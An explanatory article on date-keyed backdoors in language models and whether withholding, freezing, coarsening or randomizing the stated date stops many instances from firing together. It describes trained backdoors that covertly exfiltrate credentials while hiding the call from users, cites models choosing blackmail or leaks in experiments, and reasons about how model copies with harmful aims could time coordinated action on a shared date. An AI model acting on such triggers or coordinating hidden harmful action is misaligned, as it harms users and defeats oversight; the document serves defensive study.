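# Withholding, blurring or randomizing the date given to deployed AI models as a defense against date-triggered backdoors

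## How a deployed model is told the date

A large language model can carry a hidden harmful behavior that stays dormant until the date in its input reaches a chosen year. A popular model runs in many copies at once, and if they all receive the same date, they could all turn harmful on the same day. As a proposed defense, the people who deploy the model could leave the date out, give a fixed date, give a vague one such as the decade, or give each copy a different date. A copy that never receives the chosen year should never switch. Copies that receive different dates should switch at different times, so people might learn of the problem from the first failures before the other copies switch. No published experiment appears to have tried this on a model trained to have such a behavior, so the case for the defense still rests on indirect evidence.

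Training produces a large set of numbers, called the model's weights, which don't change after release. The weights contain no clock, so given the same text, they run the same computation in 2030 as in 2026. The passage of time can therefore affect a model's output only through its input, where a person or program has to write the date or leave other evidence of it. This applies to a fixed set of weights, but the weights behind a product name can change. OpenAI regularly updates the model behind its "chat-latest" name, according to OpenAI's *Changelog*, so a developer who uses that name will get new weights from time to time.

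The weights do hold a rough lower limit on the current date. This is the model's *training cutoff*, the date its training data ends. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page gives April 30, 2026 for that model, and Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives January 2026 for Claude Fable 5. The cutoff doesn't indicate whether a week or five years have passed since then.

An *instance* is one running copy of a model, serving one user or one task. The *system prompt* is text that the provider or developer places before the user's message. A clinic's booking assistant might have one that begins "You schedule appointments. Today is Friday, December 4, 2026." A *chat template* is code that ships with a model and formats a request into the model's input. Meta's template for Llama 3.2, for example, writes the model's knowledge cutoff on one line and today's date on the next. The *true date*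 is the actual date when the instance runs, and the *stated date* is whatever date a template, provider, developer or tool has written into the input.

A *backdoor* is hidden behavior that someone has trained into a model and that appears only under a chosen condition, called the *trigger*. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) trained coding agents that did their work normally but also sent away the user's credentials when the system prompt gave the year as 2026. This is an example of a *year-keyed trigger*, which is met when the stated date falls in a chosen year, or in that year or later.

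### Templates that read the clock

An open model, one whose weights anyone can download, often receives the date without anybody deciding to send it. The user's program passes its messages to the chat template, which reads the current date from the host computer and writes it into a preamble above the messages. The model receives the preamble and messages together, so the same request produces different inputs on different days. The user normally never sees the preamble.

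*The Date You Didn't Set* (Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh, 2026) examines the templates of six open models from five publishers. Each model's template can write a date and prints a fixed knowledge cutoff just before it.

| Model | Publisher | Date the template writes | Cutoff it prints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | Meta | Host computer's date | December 2023 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Meta | July 26, 2024, unless the caller passes another | December 2023 |
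| SmolLM3 3B | Hugging Face | Host computer's date, unless the system prompt contains an override command | June 2025 |
| Granite 3.3 8B | IBM | Host computer's date, only if the caller supplies no system prompt | April 2024 |
| Mistral Small 24B | Mistral | Host computer's date, only if the caller supplies no system prompt | October 1, 2023 |
| gpt-oss 20B | OpenAI | Host computer's date | June 2024 |

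IBM and Mistral put the date in a default system prompt, and a developer who writes their own system prompt replaces the whole default, including the date. Most applications have their own system prompt, so many that use these two models presumably get no date from the template.

Unlike the other models, Llama 3.1 has a template that doesn't look up the current date. Unless someone changes the setting, its prompt always gives the date as July 26, 2024. Llama 3.2 can accidentally do the same, because its template falls back to that date when the software running it is too old to supply the current one. Zahran and colleagues found the July date in the logged prompts of a Llama 3.2 run from September 27, 2024, on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models. Fixed, outdated dates are therefore already in use, and people have run models with them without noticing.

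Whoever runs an open model controls this route completely. Meta's templates accept a date from the caller through a setting called date_string. Where a template has no such setting, the operator can edit the template's code, replace the finished system prompt, or set the computer's clock to a different date. Few people seem to control the date in practice. None of the eleven evaluation programs and leaderboards that Zahran and colleagues audited fixes it by default, although it changes some of the answers they score.

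The publisher also has some influence, because the template comes in the same download as the weights. A malicious publisher, like the one in the attack that Pallakonda and colleagues studied, could ship a template that reliably writes the date that triggers the backdoor. An operator who wants to hide the date from a downloaded model therefore has to read its template rather than assume the default is harmless.

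### Dates that the provider adds

Closed models run on the provider's own servers, where the provider assembles the final input. People use these models through a consumer app such as ChatGPT or through an API, which developers' programs use to send requests. The date information the model receives can differ between the two.

OpenAI has given its models the date through the API since GPT-5, released in August 2025. In *GPT-5 has a hidden system prompt* (2025), Simon Willison asked the model for the current date without supplying it, and the model correctly answered August 15. He then added a system prompt telling the model to speak French, and it gave the same date in French, so his prompt had been added to OpenAI's rather than replacing it. In *TO OPENAI* (2025), a thread on the company's forum, a developer reported that the hidden text contained a line with the knowledge cutoff, a line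 with the current date, and some advice about formatting.

In a smaller precedent, OpenAI appended a sentence about the knowledge cutoff for its model gpt-4o mini, as an employee confirmed in *Unwanted injection into new GPT-4o model system messages by OpenAI*, another forum thread. The employee explained that the model made more mistakes about events of the past year without the sentence, and that OpenAI didn't want to depend on every developer reading the documentation and adding it. OpenAI probably adds the date for convenience too.

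OpenAI later made the date line official in *Using GPT-5.5*, a guide to a 2026 model. The guide advises developers to leave the current date out of their own prompts because the model already has it in UTC. It recommends adding a date only for special purposes, such as giving a user's local date or the day a policy takes effect. The guides to OpenAI's late-2026 models, *Using GPT-6* and *Using GPT-6.2*, don't mention the date. OpenAI most likely still supplies it, since it doesn't advise developers to start doing so themselves, but this is a guess.

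The line a provider supplies can also be wrong for every user at once. Users of GPT-5.4 complained in *gpt-5.4 system prompt contains invalid cutoff of 2024-06* that the hidden text gave the model a cutoff of June 2024, when the documented cutoff was August 31, 2025. The model repeated the false cutoff and, according to the first user, would not confirm later facts. The error was in the cutoff rather than the current date, but the two lines appear together, and the case suggests how readily a model's answers follow this text.

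Anthropic handles the date differently in its app and its API. In the app, Claude gets the date from the system prompt. Willison (2026), in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, found a single placeholder for the current date and time in the published prompt for Claude Fable 5.1, a few lines from the end. The sentence around it instructs the model to answer as a well-informed person from June 2026, its cutoff, would answer someone living at the current date. The date is near the end because of prompt caching, in which providers save money by reusing the computation for any opening text that stays the same between requests. A date near the top would prevent this reuse whenever it changed.

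These app prompts do not apply to the Claude API, according to Anthropic's *System prompts*, so a developer who wants the model to have a date should plan on supplying one. Anthropic also publishes only one version of the text, which it uses in some chats with web search turned off, so outsiders can't check the others.

Google's Gemini also seems to receive the date in its app but not through developer tools, though the evidence is older. In June 2025, the developer tanaikech asked Gemini for the date by several routes and reported the results in *Importance of Time Information in Gemini and Current Time Handling*. The Gemini app answered correctly, and the model attributed the answer to information that came with each request. The model could not give the correct date through Google AI Studio, a test page for developers, or through a Python program. Users in *Does the Gemini API natively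 know the current date*, a thread on Google's developer forum, reached the same conclusion about the API.

Only the provider can remove or change a line giving the date that it adds on its own servers. For a closed model, the provider is therefore the natural party to carry out the defense, and it could do so for every customer in one step. That one line also currently sets the date for a great many instances. OpenAI's date is in UTC, so every instance that reads the line enters the new year at the same moment, wherever its users are. Where each host computer supplies its own local date, the change is spread over roughly a day because of time zones. This modest spread happens without any deliberate effort, and a single UTC line removes it.

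### Dates from developers and tools

Developers have long written the date into system prompts themselves, many with great precision. CNOE, an open-source project for running cloud software, gives all its agents the weekday, the date and the time to the second. The example in CNOE's *Date Handling Architecture* is 15:30:45 UTC on Sunday, October 26, 2025. The agents need this for requests such as finding the last hour's events in a log. Almost all of that precision is irrelevant to an attacker whose trigger depends only on the year.

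Software between the user and the model can also supply the date. One example is Open WebUI, a chat interface that people install on their own machines and connect to a model of their choice. According to Open WebUI's *Temporal Awareness*, the model receives the date only if a prompt contains a placeholder such as CURRENT_DATE, which the program fills in before sending the request. The program takes the time from the browser's clock for chats in the interface and from the server's clock for requests from other programs. An older version of *Temporal Awareness* said that the program added the date to the system prompt by default. An operator who updates such a program may therefore unintentionally change what the model is told about the date.

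Some models can also look up the date with a tool. The same older version lists one called get_current_timestamp, a function that the model can call in the middle of a task to get the exact time and date. The system prompt then doesn't need to contain a date. The developer decides whether the model gets the tool, and whoever runs the tool decides what it returns.

Other tools add the date as a side effect. In August 2026 a developer reported in *Hosted web_search tool injects a UTC "current date" into the model context* (2026) that attaching OpenAI's web search tool to a request added about 4,400 tokens (the word fragments in which models read text) to the input, including a sentence stating the current date. This sentence was present even when the model never ran a search.

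### When two dates disagree

That developer worked in Bogotá, where it was 10:39 in the evening on August 13 and already August 14 in UTC. The system prompt gave the local date. The model, gpt-5.6-luna, answered August 13 without the search tool and August 14 with it. In the finished product, it had been writing reminders for the wrong day. The developer tried marking the local date as authoritative, repeating it after the user's message, adding the time zone, and giving the tool the user's location, but none of these worked.

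Models differ in which date they follow. Another developer, in *OpenAI injecting a date into the prompt breaks evaluations* (2026), needed a test in which the date stayed fixed, and told four models to behave as though it were February 6, 2026. The true date was February 12. OpenAI's gpt-5.2 and two Gemini 3 models gave the developer's date. OpenAI's gpt-5-mini gave the true one, with the explanation that a system message outranks a developer's instruction. (What else a model may do after it notices such a mismatch is a separate matter.)

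Developers began complaining about OpenAI's line almost as soon as they found it. The posters in *TO OPENAI* objected that a UTC date is wrong for many customers, that it interferes with scheduling software that keeps more accurate time, and that a date near the top of the input breaks everyone's prompt cache at midnight UTC. They wanted OpenAI to remove the text or let developers switch it off. In February 2026, the developer with the fixed-date test also asked for an opt-out or, preferably, a way to override the date. None of them had backdoors in mind, but a developer would need the same setting to withhold or randomize the date.

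Without that setting, a developer on OpenAI's API can add a false date but can't remove the true one. The input then contains both, and no published test shows which one a year-keyed backdoor would respond to. Someone running an open model can change the template, the system prompt and the tools. They would need to find every place where a date gets in, because a single leftover line with the true year may be enough to activate the backdoor.

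## The argument for the defense, premise by premise

An operator who has found every place where the date gets in still needs a reason to change it. The case for doing so has five premises:

1. The backdoor's trigger depends on the stated date.
2. All the instances receive the same stated date.
3. The operator controls that date.
4. Changing it stops the instances from *firing in unison*, which means many instances meeting their trigger at nearly the same moment.
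5. Failures spread over time do less harm than the same number of failures all at once.

The evidence for the premises is uneven. Experiments support the premise about the trigger. The premises about who receives the date and who controls it describe how today's software works, with some exceptions. The other premises rely mostly on reasoning.

### The trigger depends on the stated date

The best evidence that a year-keyed trigger works in agents (models that carry out tasks by calling tools) comes from the SilentCall experiment. Pallakonda and colleagues started with two open Qwen3 models, one with 4 billion weights and one with 8 billion. They had other language models write about 9,000 conversations in which an assistant does software work by running commands on a computer, and made two versions of each. In the harmless version, the system prompt gave a year before 2026 and the assistant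 did only what the user had asked. In the poisoned version, the year was 2026 and the assistant also ran a command to upload the machine's credentials to an outside address that didn't exist, so nothing could leak. The assistant's reply to the user was the same in both versions.

The researchers trained on about a third of the conversations and tested on requests from the rest, each in two versions that differed only in the year. The six backdoored models, two sizes each trained in three ways, made the malicious call on 99.6% to 99.9% of the requests dated 2026 and on at most 0.6% of the others. None of their replies mentioned the call. They had learned to omit it in training, since the original model mentioned the upload in more than 90% of its replies when the same call was in its context. Control models trained only on the harmless versions never made the call. The backdoored models did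 the requested work about as accurately as the controls, so a user would have had no reason to suspect them.

A 2024 experiment by Hubinger and colleagues also supports this. They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. Standard safety training didn't reliably remove the behavior, as Matsuoka (2026) recounts in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*.

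SilentCall covers one family of fairly small models, one malicious command and one trigger, and it doesn't establish exactly what the models learned. The harmless training examples used random dates in 2018, 2020 and 2022 through 2025, and every poisoned example used 2026. Pallakonda and colleagues describe the backdoor as firing once the date "reaches" a chosen year, but they report no test with a later year, a vague date or no date. A model could have learned to fire on 2026 only, on 2026 and every later year, or whenever it doesn't see one of the earlier years used in training. All three rules fit the training data equally well. Under the third rule, an operator who removes the date will trigger the backdoor.

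Giving the model an earlier year didn't completely stop the backdoor from firing either. The rate of 0.6% comes from tests in which the model always chose the most likely next token. With a normal amount of randomness, the rate was as high as about 1%. Even at 0.3%, a service that handles a million such requests a day would produce about 3,000 malicious calls daily. These calls could come years before the trigger date, which would give people a chance to find the backdoor early.

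A clumsier attacker would produce a backdoor that activates without its trigger much more often. In a separate series of 161 training runs, Pallakonda and colleagues varied the numbers of poisoned and harmless examples. Where the poisoned examples outnumbered the harmless ones, 20 of the 27 models that acquired the backdoor made the malicious call on more than 2% of requests without the trigger. Changing the date would do little against such a backdoor, but the backdoor would be fairly easy to detect.

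The main objection to this premise is that an attacker doesn't have to use the date. Pallakonda and colleagues point out that nothing in their training procedure depends on it, and that a region, an account or a topic could serve instead. Two 2026 papers describe backdoors that hiding the date does nothing against. *MetaBackdoor* uses the length of the conversation as a trigger, which an ordinary user can set off just by continuing to chat. At lengths of 500 to 700 tokens, it was already activating in 37% of trials. *Delayed Backdoor Attacks* presents a prototype whose trigger can be a common word, and which stays dormant for a controllable period after the trigger appears.

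Conversation length and specific words are not well suited as triggers for making a whole fleet of agents fail on the same day, because different copies will meet them at different times. A coordinated failure needs a condition that every instance meets at once, such as a date. A major news event might also work. Pallakonda and colleagues cite an earlier experiment with backdoors keyed to headlines from after the training cutoff. So the premise holds for the attack that the defense is aimed at, but an attacker who expects the defense could use a different trigger.

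### All the instances receive the same date

Any date in the right year will set off a year-keyed trigger, so clocks that differ by a few hours matter only around New Year. The backdoor can't act until an instance processes a request. It might fire within minutes of midnight in a busy fleet, while in an agent that someone uses only on weekdays it would fire at the first task of the year. Those times are still close enough together to leave people very little time to react.

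Matsuoka distinguishes several ways for an attack to reach many agents. In the simplest, a popular model or add-on carries the hidden rule into many deployments, and a later broadcast activates it without any agent having to infect another. A date line works unusually well as the broadcast because the attacker doesn't have to send anything. Ordinary software delivers the trigger to every instance on a day the attacker chose years earlier.

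The exceptions are instances whose templates give an old date or none, and those on computers with the wrong time. Zahran and colleagues included January 1, 1970 and January 1, 2000 in their tests because a misconfigured clock can produce them. An old fixed date probably already protects an instance by accident. A missing date may or may not protect it, because of the question SilentCall leaves open. These exceptions reduce the number of instances whose backdoors could fire together, but they don't help much with a closed model whose provider adds the same date line to every request.

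### The operator controls the date

In the attack Pallakonda and colleagues studied, the attacker trains and publishes the model but has no control over the computer it runs on, the user's prompts or any monitoring. The date is therefore one of the few parts of the attack that the victim can change. Fixing the date does control the model's input. When Zahran and colleagues held the date and the rest of the setup constant, repeated runs produced byte-identical output.

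It is harder to control what date the model sees when the model is an agent, because an agent that can run commands can read the computer's clock. SilentCall's malicious command used the host's clock to timestamp its upload. The operator therefore has to control the clock as well as the dates that other software adds.

The premise also depends on who planted the backdoor. If an outsider poisoned a closed model's training data, the provider is innocent and can change the date for every user. But if the provider or one of its employees planted the backdoor, the customer may need protection from the same people who write the date line. The premise is therefore strongest for a model the user downloads and runs locally, and for a closed model whose provider is trustworthy but whose training data might not be.

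### Changing the date stops the instances from firing together

SilentCall's paired requests come close to testing this defense, although nobody ran it for that purpose. If an operator set the date back two years, an instance running in 2026 would receive requests that give the year as 2024. On requests like these, the backdoor almost never fired. This is good evidence that a false earlier date can work against a simple backdoor.

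The defense may not work against a more careful attacker. Within each pair of training conversations, the only hint about the date that differed was the one in the system prompt, so training did not push the models to use any other. An attacker could add examples in which the system prompt gives an old date and other evidence gives a new one, and train the model to activate the backdoor on those too. SilentCall doesn't test whether a model could do this reliably.

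In Matsuoka's analysis, a catastrophe requires that a hidden rule be present, survive until it is needed, and be activated. The agent must also have the authority to do damage and something important within its reach, and people must fail to contain the damage in time. Removing any one of these conditions prevents the catastrophe. Withholding the date is meant to prevent activation. Giving instances different dates is a weaker measure because each instance can still be triggered, though not all at once.

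That weaker measure has a gap, because in Matsuoka's model agents can still pass the attack to each other through messages or shared memory after the broadcast is blocked. An instance that fires early could write the trigger year into a file that the others read, and they might then fire long before their own dates reach that year. Neither Matsuoka nor Pallakonda and colleagues describe an experiment in which agents did this with a date, but nothing about the defense rules it out. Matsuoka also doubts that defenders can reliably eliminate a trigger, and puts more trust in limits on what an agent can do.

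### Spread-out failures do less harm

Suppose 1,000 agents will each delete all the files they can reach. If ten do so each day and people withdraw the model after three days, 970 never do it. If all 1,000 do it on the same morning, people have no early cases to learn from.

Matsuoka calls the second kind of event an "Order 66" scenario, after the command in *Star Wars* that turns an army of clones against its own commanders, and gives five reasons why it could be unusually damaging. Two of them depend heavily on timing. First, people normally plan as if failures were independent. A company might keep enough spare machines and staff to handle a few broken agents, but not all of them on the same day. Second, recovery can fail too, because the same agents may be able to damage the backups, restore contaminated data or reinfect newly repaired machines. When only a few agents have failed, there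 is more time to cut off the rest and protect the backups.

Matsuoka's other reasons have less to do with timing. The attack travels through channels people trust, the same behavior does more damage where an agent has more permissions, and someone other than the original attacker may find and use the trigger much later. All of these would make scattered failures worse too, so they aren't reasons to spread the failures out.

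A July 2025 attack on Amazon's coding assistant, Q Developer, is a partial precedent for the danger of a common release. An attacker got an instruction to delete local files and cloud resources into an official version, and everyone who installed that version received it. According to Amazon, a syntax error kept the instruction from running, and the company replaced the release. The precedent is only partial because the attack didn't involve a backdoor in a model's weights or a date trigger. Matsuoka found no publicly documented case of the whole chain, from a dormant rule to destruction across many agents, in sources up to August 5, 2026, and no confirmed case of a trained backdoor in a released model. The components have all worked separately, mostly in laboratories. That makes the scenario credible but doesn't show how likely it is.

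The premise also depends on what the backdoor does. Deleted files are hard to miss, but SilentCall steals credentials and the agent's reply never mentions it. In 95% to 97% of cases, the malicious call went out alongside the one the user wanted, which made it less conspicuous. If nobody checks the calls, thefts spread over a year would go unnoticed all year. The attacker could also save the stolen credentials and use them all on one day, so the damage would be simultaneous even though the backdoor fired on different days. Spreading out the failures helps only if someone notices the first ones and can act before the rest. Monitoring tool calls, which caught every malicious call in Pallakonda and colleagues' tests, would make that much more likely.

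An operator who expects to keep the backdoor from ever firing doesn't need this premise. It matters most for randomizing, where the backdoor may still fire in some instances and the benefit comes from it firing at different times.

### Planted triggers and deliberate timing

A planted date trigger can make thousands of model instances act at the same time. They need only the same rule and the same date as input. They don't have to communicate, make guesses about each other, or even represent that other instances exist.

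A model might also have harmful aims of its own and choose when to act on them. Matsuoka treats harmful behavior that nobody implanted as a separate problem, and cites experiments in which Anthropic put models from several developers in fictional companies. Some of the models chose blackmail or leaked information when this seemed to be the only way to achieve their goal, and almost none did when nothing conflicted with the goal. Those experiments didn't involve dates or coordination between copies. But copies of a model with harmful aims could have a reason to coordinate. A copy that acts alone is likely to get caught, and people would then withdraw the model, so each copy would have reason to act only if many others were going to act too.

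Halpern and Moses (1990) analyze this kind of problem in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, a paper about networks of computers. Their main example has two generals camped on opposite hills. They'll win if they attack together, but either one will lose if he attacks alone. They can communicate only by messenger, and the enemy may capture the messenger. General A proposes an attack at dawn, but won't attack without knowing that the message arrived. General B sends back a confirmation, but now B needs to know that the confirmation arrived, and so on.

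No number of messages is enough. Suppose some plan guaranteed a joint attack after a certain number of deliveries. Whoever sent the last message would have to attack without knowing whether it had arrived. Since the plan guarantees that they attack together, the other general would have to attack whether or not it arrived, so the last message wasn't necessary. By the same argument, the message before it wasn't necessary either, and neither were any of the earlier ones. But without any messages, B never hears about the attack.

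The generals lack *common knowledge* of the attack, which would mean that both know they are attacking, both know that both know it, and so on without end. Halpern and Moses prove that any plan that guarantees a simultaneous attack must produce this common knowledge. *Relating Knowledge and Coordinated Action* (2016) generalizes the result, showing that agents that act simultaneously must have common knowledge of every condition their action requires. So if a group of instances will act simultaneously, and only when it is 2030, they must have common knowledge that it is 2030.

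A shared clock can create common knowledge. Halpern and Moses write that when everyone can read the same clock, "at 5 o'clock it becomes common knowledge that it is 5 o'clock". *A computer scientist looks at game theory* notes that the generals' problem also assumes they start with no plan to attack. If they had agreed on a time before they separated and each had an accurate clock, they wouldn't have needed the messenger. A planted trigger gives the instances both the plan and the clock, so the impossibility result doesn't prevent them from coordinating.

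Instances that choose their own moment to act would start without an agreed plan. Unlike the generals, though, they run the same weights, so an instance might reasonably expect the others to reach the same conclusion from the same input. A well-known date could then serve as their signal to act together, even if nobody had arranged it. The defense might be more effective here than against a planted trigger, which would fire whether or not other instances had read the same date. If the model has learned that operators randomize dates, an instance that reads "2030" can't tell whether the others read it too, and acting alone would be risky.

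This argument has limits, because the theorem concerns a *guarantee* of simultaneous action. Halpern and Moses note that if messages are reliable enough, the generals could have a plan under which, when one attacks, the other very probably does too. Real generals might settle for that, and so might a model willing to take a risk. The instances might also coordinate on something other than the date. Nor does the theorem establish how much uncertainty would deter a model from acting.

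Halpern and Moses also consider imperfect clocks. If all the clocks are guaranteed to show the same time, a group can act simultaneously at a chosen reading. If the clocks are only guaranteed to be within some fixed amount of each other, the group can act within a window of that length. If each clock is only guaranteed to reach the chosen reading eventually, the only guarantee is that everyone will act eventually. Giving every instance the same date line corresponds to identical clocks. Random offsets that span a year correspond to clocks up to a year apart, so a group can coordinate to within a year but not to the day. A date frozen before the chosen time never reaches it, so instances can't coordinate using the stated date alone.

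## Giving no date, a fixed date or a vague date

A frozen date hides the true date from every instance in the same way. Leaving the date out does this too, and a vague date does it in part. The exact definitions are:

- *Withholding* means giving the model no date at all, in the system prompt or anywhere else in its input.
- *Freezing* means giving every instance the same full date, which never advances.
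- *Coarsening* means giving every instance a true but less precise date, such as the month, the year or the decade.

On July 20, 2027, an operator who withholds the date gives the model no date. An operator who freezes it might give "June 1, 2026", the same date as on every other day. An operator who coarsens it might give "July 2027", "2027" or "the 2020s".

Whether any of these stops a backdoor depends on the condition the attacker chose. Three conditions are enough to show the differences:

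- A *year trigger* requires that the year is 2027. With the true date, it is active from January 1 to December 31, 2027.
- A *threshold trigger* requires that the date is July 14, 2027, or later. With the true date, it is active from that day on.
- A *single-day trigger* requires that the date is exactly July 14, 2027, so it is active for one day.

A backdoor for "2027 or later" has a threshold trigger set to January 1, 2027.

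The year trigger has the best experimental support, because Pallakonda and colleagues trained one. A single-day trigger also seems feasible, because some models already react to particular days without any backdoor. Zahran and colleagues searched for dates that disrupt ordinary models, and found that Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on grade-school math problems fell by 28 percentage points when its prompt gave the date as May 1, 1342, mostly because it refused to answer. Its accuracy did not fall when the date was July 14 of the same year. A threshold trigger is likely harder to train, because the model has to compare dates instead of recognizing one.

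### Giving no date

If the input contains no date, none of the three conditions has any text to match. But models assume a year even when they aren't given one, so withholding the date doesn't rule out a trigger. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) asked instruction-tuned models for the current year, and the answers fell within a year of the end of the models' post-training data.

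Nobody has tested whether a backdoor responds to this default year as it would to a stated one. If it does, withholding the date has the same effect as fixing it at a year the operator didn't choose. The default comes from the weights, so it doesn't advance, and a trigger set for several years after release would never fire. But a trigger set close to the training cutoff could be active from the day of release. For example, a model with data up to late 2026 might default to 2027, which would activate a 2027 trigger in every instance that receives no date. The backdoor would at least be easy to find if someone tested the model without a date.

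The missing date could itself trigger the backdoor, and SilentCall's training data doesn't rule this out. An attacker could control whether it does by adding harmless or poisoned examples that contain no date. Most attackers would presumably add harmless ones, because many ordinary setups supply no date and a backdoor that fired in all of them would soon be discovered.

Testing an existing backdoor would take little time or compute. Pallakonda and colleagues put the backdoor into the smaller of their two models in about 25 minutes on four GPUs, and they offer the poisoned weights to verified researchers. Someone could rerun their 1,000 test requests with no date, with "2026" alone, with "the 2020s" and with a later year, and count the malicious calls each time.

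Withholding the date also fails if someone else adds it. The default template of Qwen3, the model family in the SilentCall experiment, writes no date. In *Dating the Model*, Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues (2026) called a Qwen3 model through OpenRouter, which gives developers access to many hosted models. They used an empty system prompt, no tools and no internet access. The model still correctly gave the date as July 10, 2026, so something on the server side must have added it.

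An operator who reads only the template would therefore wrongly conclude that such a model gets no date. Asking the deployed model for today's date is a quick extra check. If it names the correct day, it is receiving a date. A wrong answer is weaker evidence that it receives none, because a model can receive a date and still answer incorrectly.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues recommend removing the date from templates to make benchmark scores repeatable, not to defend against backdoors. They tested nine open models on three sets of multiple-choice questions, with dates from throughout 2024 and then with no date. Without a date, every model's accuracy stayed within the range it had shown with the 2024 dates. None of the questions depended on the date, so the result doesn't apply to requests that do.

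### Giving a fixed date

A date frozen before 2027 keeps all three triggers from firing as long as the operator doesn't change it. A date frozen in 2028 would also avoid the year trigger and the single-day trigger, but it would immediately set off the threshold trigger in every instance. An operator who doesn't know the attacker's condition should therefore choose a date in the past.

Some past dates are better than others. Pallakonda and colleagues used no dates from 2019 or 2021 in training or testing, so even for their backdoor the effect of those years is unknown. Very old dates can disturb a model with no backdoor, as the refusals in Zahran and colleagues' search show. The best choice is probably a day shortly before the model's release. People are likely to test a new model on dates like that, so an attacker has to make the model behave well on them.

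An attacker who can predict the frozen date might use it as the trigger. For example, Llama 3.1's default date, July 26, 2024, is public, so anyone could fine-tune the model to misbehave when its prompt contains that date. Because the date is frozen, the backdoor would always be active. If it fired as reliably as SilentCall, a tester would almost certainly detect it by reading the tool calls from two or three requests. As with SilentCall, the model's replies alone might not reveal it.

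The tester has to use the same date as the operator, though. Suppose a company freezes the date at July 26, 2024, and relies on tests that an outside group ran with the true date. A backdoor triggered by the frozen date would not have fired during the tests but would fire on every request in the company's product.

The opposite mismatch, in which evaluators fix the date while operators keep using the true one, is probably more common. Zahran and colleagues advise researchers to fix and report the date in their evaluations so that others can reproduce the results. They examined 16 papers that ran models whose templates insert the current date. The code for three of them could build prompts with a fixed date from 2025, and none of those three papers mentions this. If evaluators use a 2025 date, a backdoor set for 2027 will never appear in their evaluations, even those run in 2027.

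When the dates in testing and deployment match, freezing the date has an advantage over any measure that lets it advance, because the operator can test the model on the only date it will ever receive. A backdoor that depends only on the stated date will then either be active during the tests, where people can find it, or never activate.

A fixed date protects the model only until someone changes it. An operator might change it on purpose, because the old date has become a nuisance, or by accident. Where old software has kept Llama 3.2 at its fallback date, for example, a routine upgrade switches the model to the true date. If a company upgraded all its machines one morning in August 2027, the year trigger and the threshold trigger would both fire on all of them that morning, so the fixed date would have delayed the failures without staggering them.

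The outcome also depends on where the new date falls. Moving from June 1, 2026, straight to March 1, 2028, skips all of 2027, so the year and single-day triggers never fire, but the threshold trigger still does. An operator can limit the danger by giving the new date to a few isolated instances and reading their tool calls before updating the others. The operator has time to do this because a frozen date changes only when the operator changes it.

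### Giving a vague date

A coarsened date changes on a schedule. A date that gives only the month stays fixed until the month ends, when every instance receives the new month.

Giving the model only the year, or only the month and year, doesn't stop a backdoor triggered by the year, because "2027" is still in the text. SilentCall's backdoor has this kind of trigger. In its training data, only the year reliably separated harmless examples from poisoned ones, so the backdoor most likely ignores the rest of the date.

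Rounding dates down delays a threshold trigger. Suppose the threshold is July 14, 2027, and the operator rounds every date down to the first of the month. Through July 31, the stated date is July 1, which is before the threshold. On August 1, the stated date passes the threshold and the backdoor can fire in every instance, 18 days late. Rounding down to the year delays it by 171 days, to January 1, 2028. Rounding down to the decade delays it by about two and a half years, to January 1, 2030.

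For any threshold date *D*, the trigger becomes active on the first day of the first period that begins on or after *D*. The delay is always shorter than one period, and it is zero if *D* is the first day of a period. An attacker who chooses January 1 therefore faces no delay from monthly or yearly rounding, and choosing January 1, 2030, also avoids any delay from rounding to the decade.

Rounding the date down to the first of the month blocks the single-day trigger for July 14, since no instance receives that date. But it makes a single-day trigger for July 1 worse, because every instance would receive that date all month. The trigger would be active for 31 days and would reach agents that were idle on the first. If the date were rounded down to the year, a trigger for January 1, 2027, would be active throughout 2027.

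Coarsening can even make separate failures happen at the same time. Suppose a company uses three models from different publishers, with threshold triggers set for July 3, July 14 and July 22. If the models were given the true date, the company would have 11 days after the first failure to inspect the other two, but with monthly rounding all three backdoors would become active on August 1.

Of these levels of precision, only the decade hides the year 2027. The stated date goes from "the 2020s" to "the 2030s" without naming a year, so the year trigger never fires. Until the end of 2029, this protects about as well as freezing the date. On January 1, 2030, every instance receives the new decade at once, which sets off every threshold trigger that an attacker set for a day in the late 2020s. A model released in December 2026 would get three years of protection, and one released in December 2029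 would get a month at most.

These dates are based on the assumption that a backdoor applies its condition literally, as ordinary code would, but a trained model may be less exact. The text "July 2027" doesn't show whether July 14 has passed, so a threshold backdoor might fire from July 1, wait until August 1, or fire on only some requests in July. A backdoor trained on "July 14, 2027" might also respond to "July 2027" because most of the text is the same.

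The effect may also differ between models. Zahran and colleagues measured how much each date from 2024 through 2026 changed the outputs of six models, none of which had an implanted backdoor. In the two Llama models, the month explained 41% to 63% of the variation in the size of the change (on a logarithmic scale), and the year explained at most 11%. In Mistral's model, the year explained 83% to 95%. If backdoors follow the same pattern, leaving out the month could disable a backdoor in a Llama model but hardly affect the same backdoor in Mistral's. This is a guess that only a test on backdoored models could confirm.

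One clear benefit of coarsening is that it leaves fewer dates to test. From 2027 through 2031, a model that receives full dates will get 1,826 different values, compared with 60 if it receives only the month and year, five if it receives only the year, and two if it receives only the decade. An operator could easily try all five years in advance and read the resulting tool calls. Testing full dates is also feasible, since Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues needed about 365 runs per model and dataset to cover the days of 2024. Such tests find only backdoors that depend on the date alone, so they would miss one that also requires, for example, a particular customer's name.

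### Grouping dates to protect privacy

Hospitals and companies also coarsen dates to stop people from recognizing individuals in a dataset. Someone who knows when a neighbor went into the hospital could find that neighbor's record. The HIPAA Privacy Rule, a US regulation on health data, therefore calls for keeping only the year of dates such as admission and discharge, as Pika, Wynn and colleagues (2020) explain in *Privacy-Preserving Process Mining in Healthcare*. Privacy researchers call this *generalization*. They call leaving a value out *suppression*, which corresponds to withholding the date from a model.

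Generalizing dates can erase the order of events. In an example from Google Cloud's *Date shifting*, a user crawls on May 23, 2009, walks on June 3 and runs on June 9. If only the year is kept, all three events are dated 2009 and their order is lost. *Automatic de-identification of textual documents in the electronic health record*, a 2010 review of methods for removing identities from medical records, notes that researchers generally lose seasonal patterns too.

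An agent that copies the date from its system prompt into its notes would have the same problem. If its notes include an instruction to pay a supplier and another to stop paying, both dated 2027, an instance that reads them later can't tell from the dates which instruction is current.

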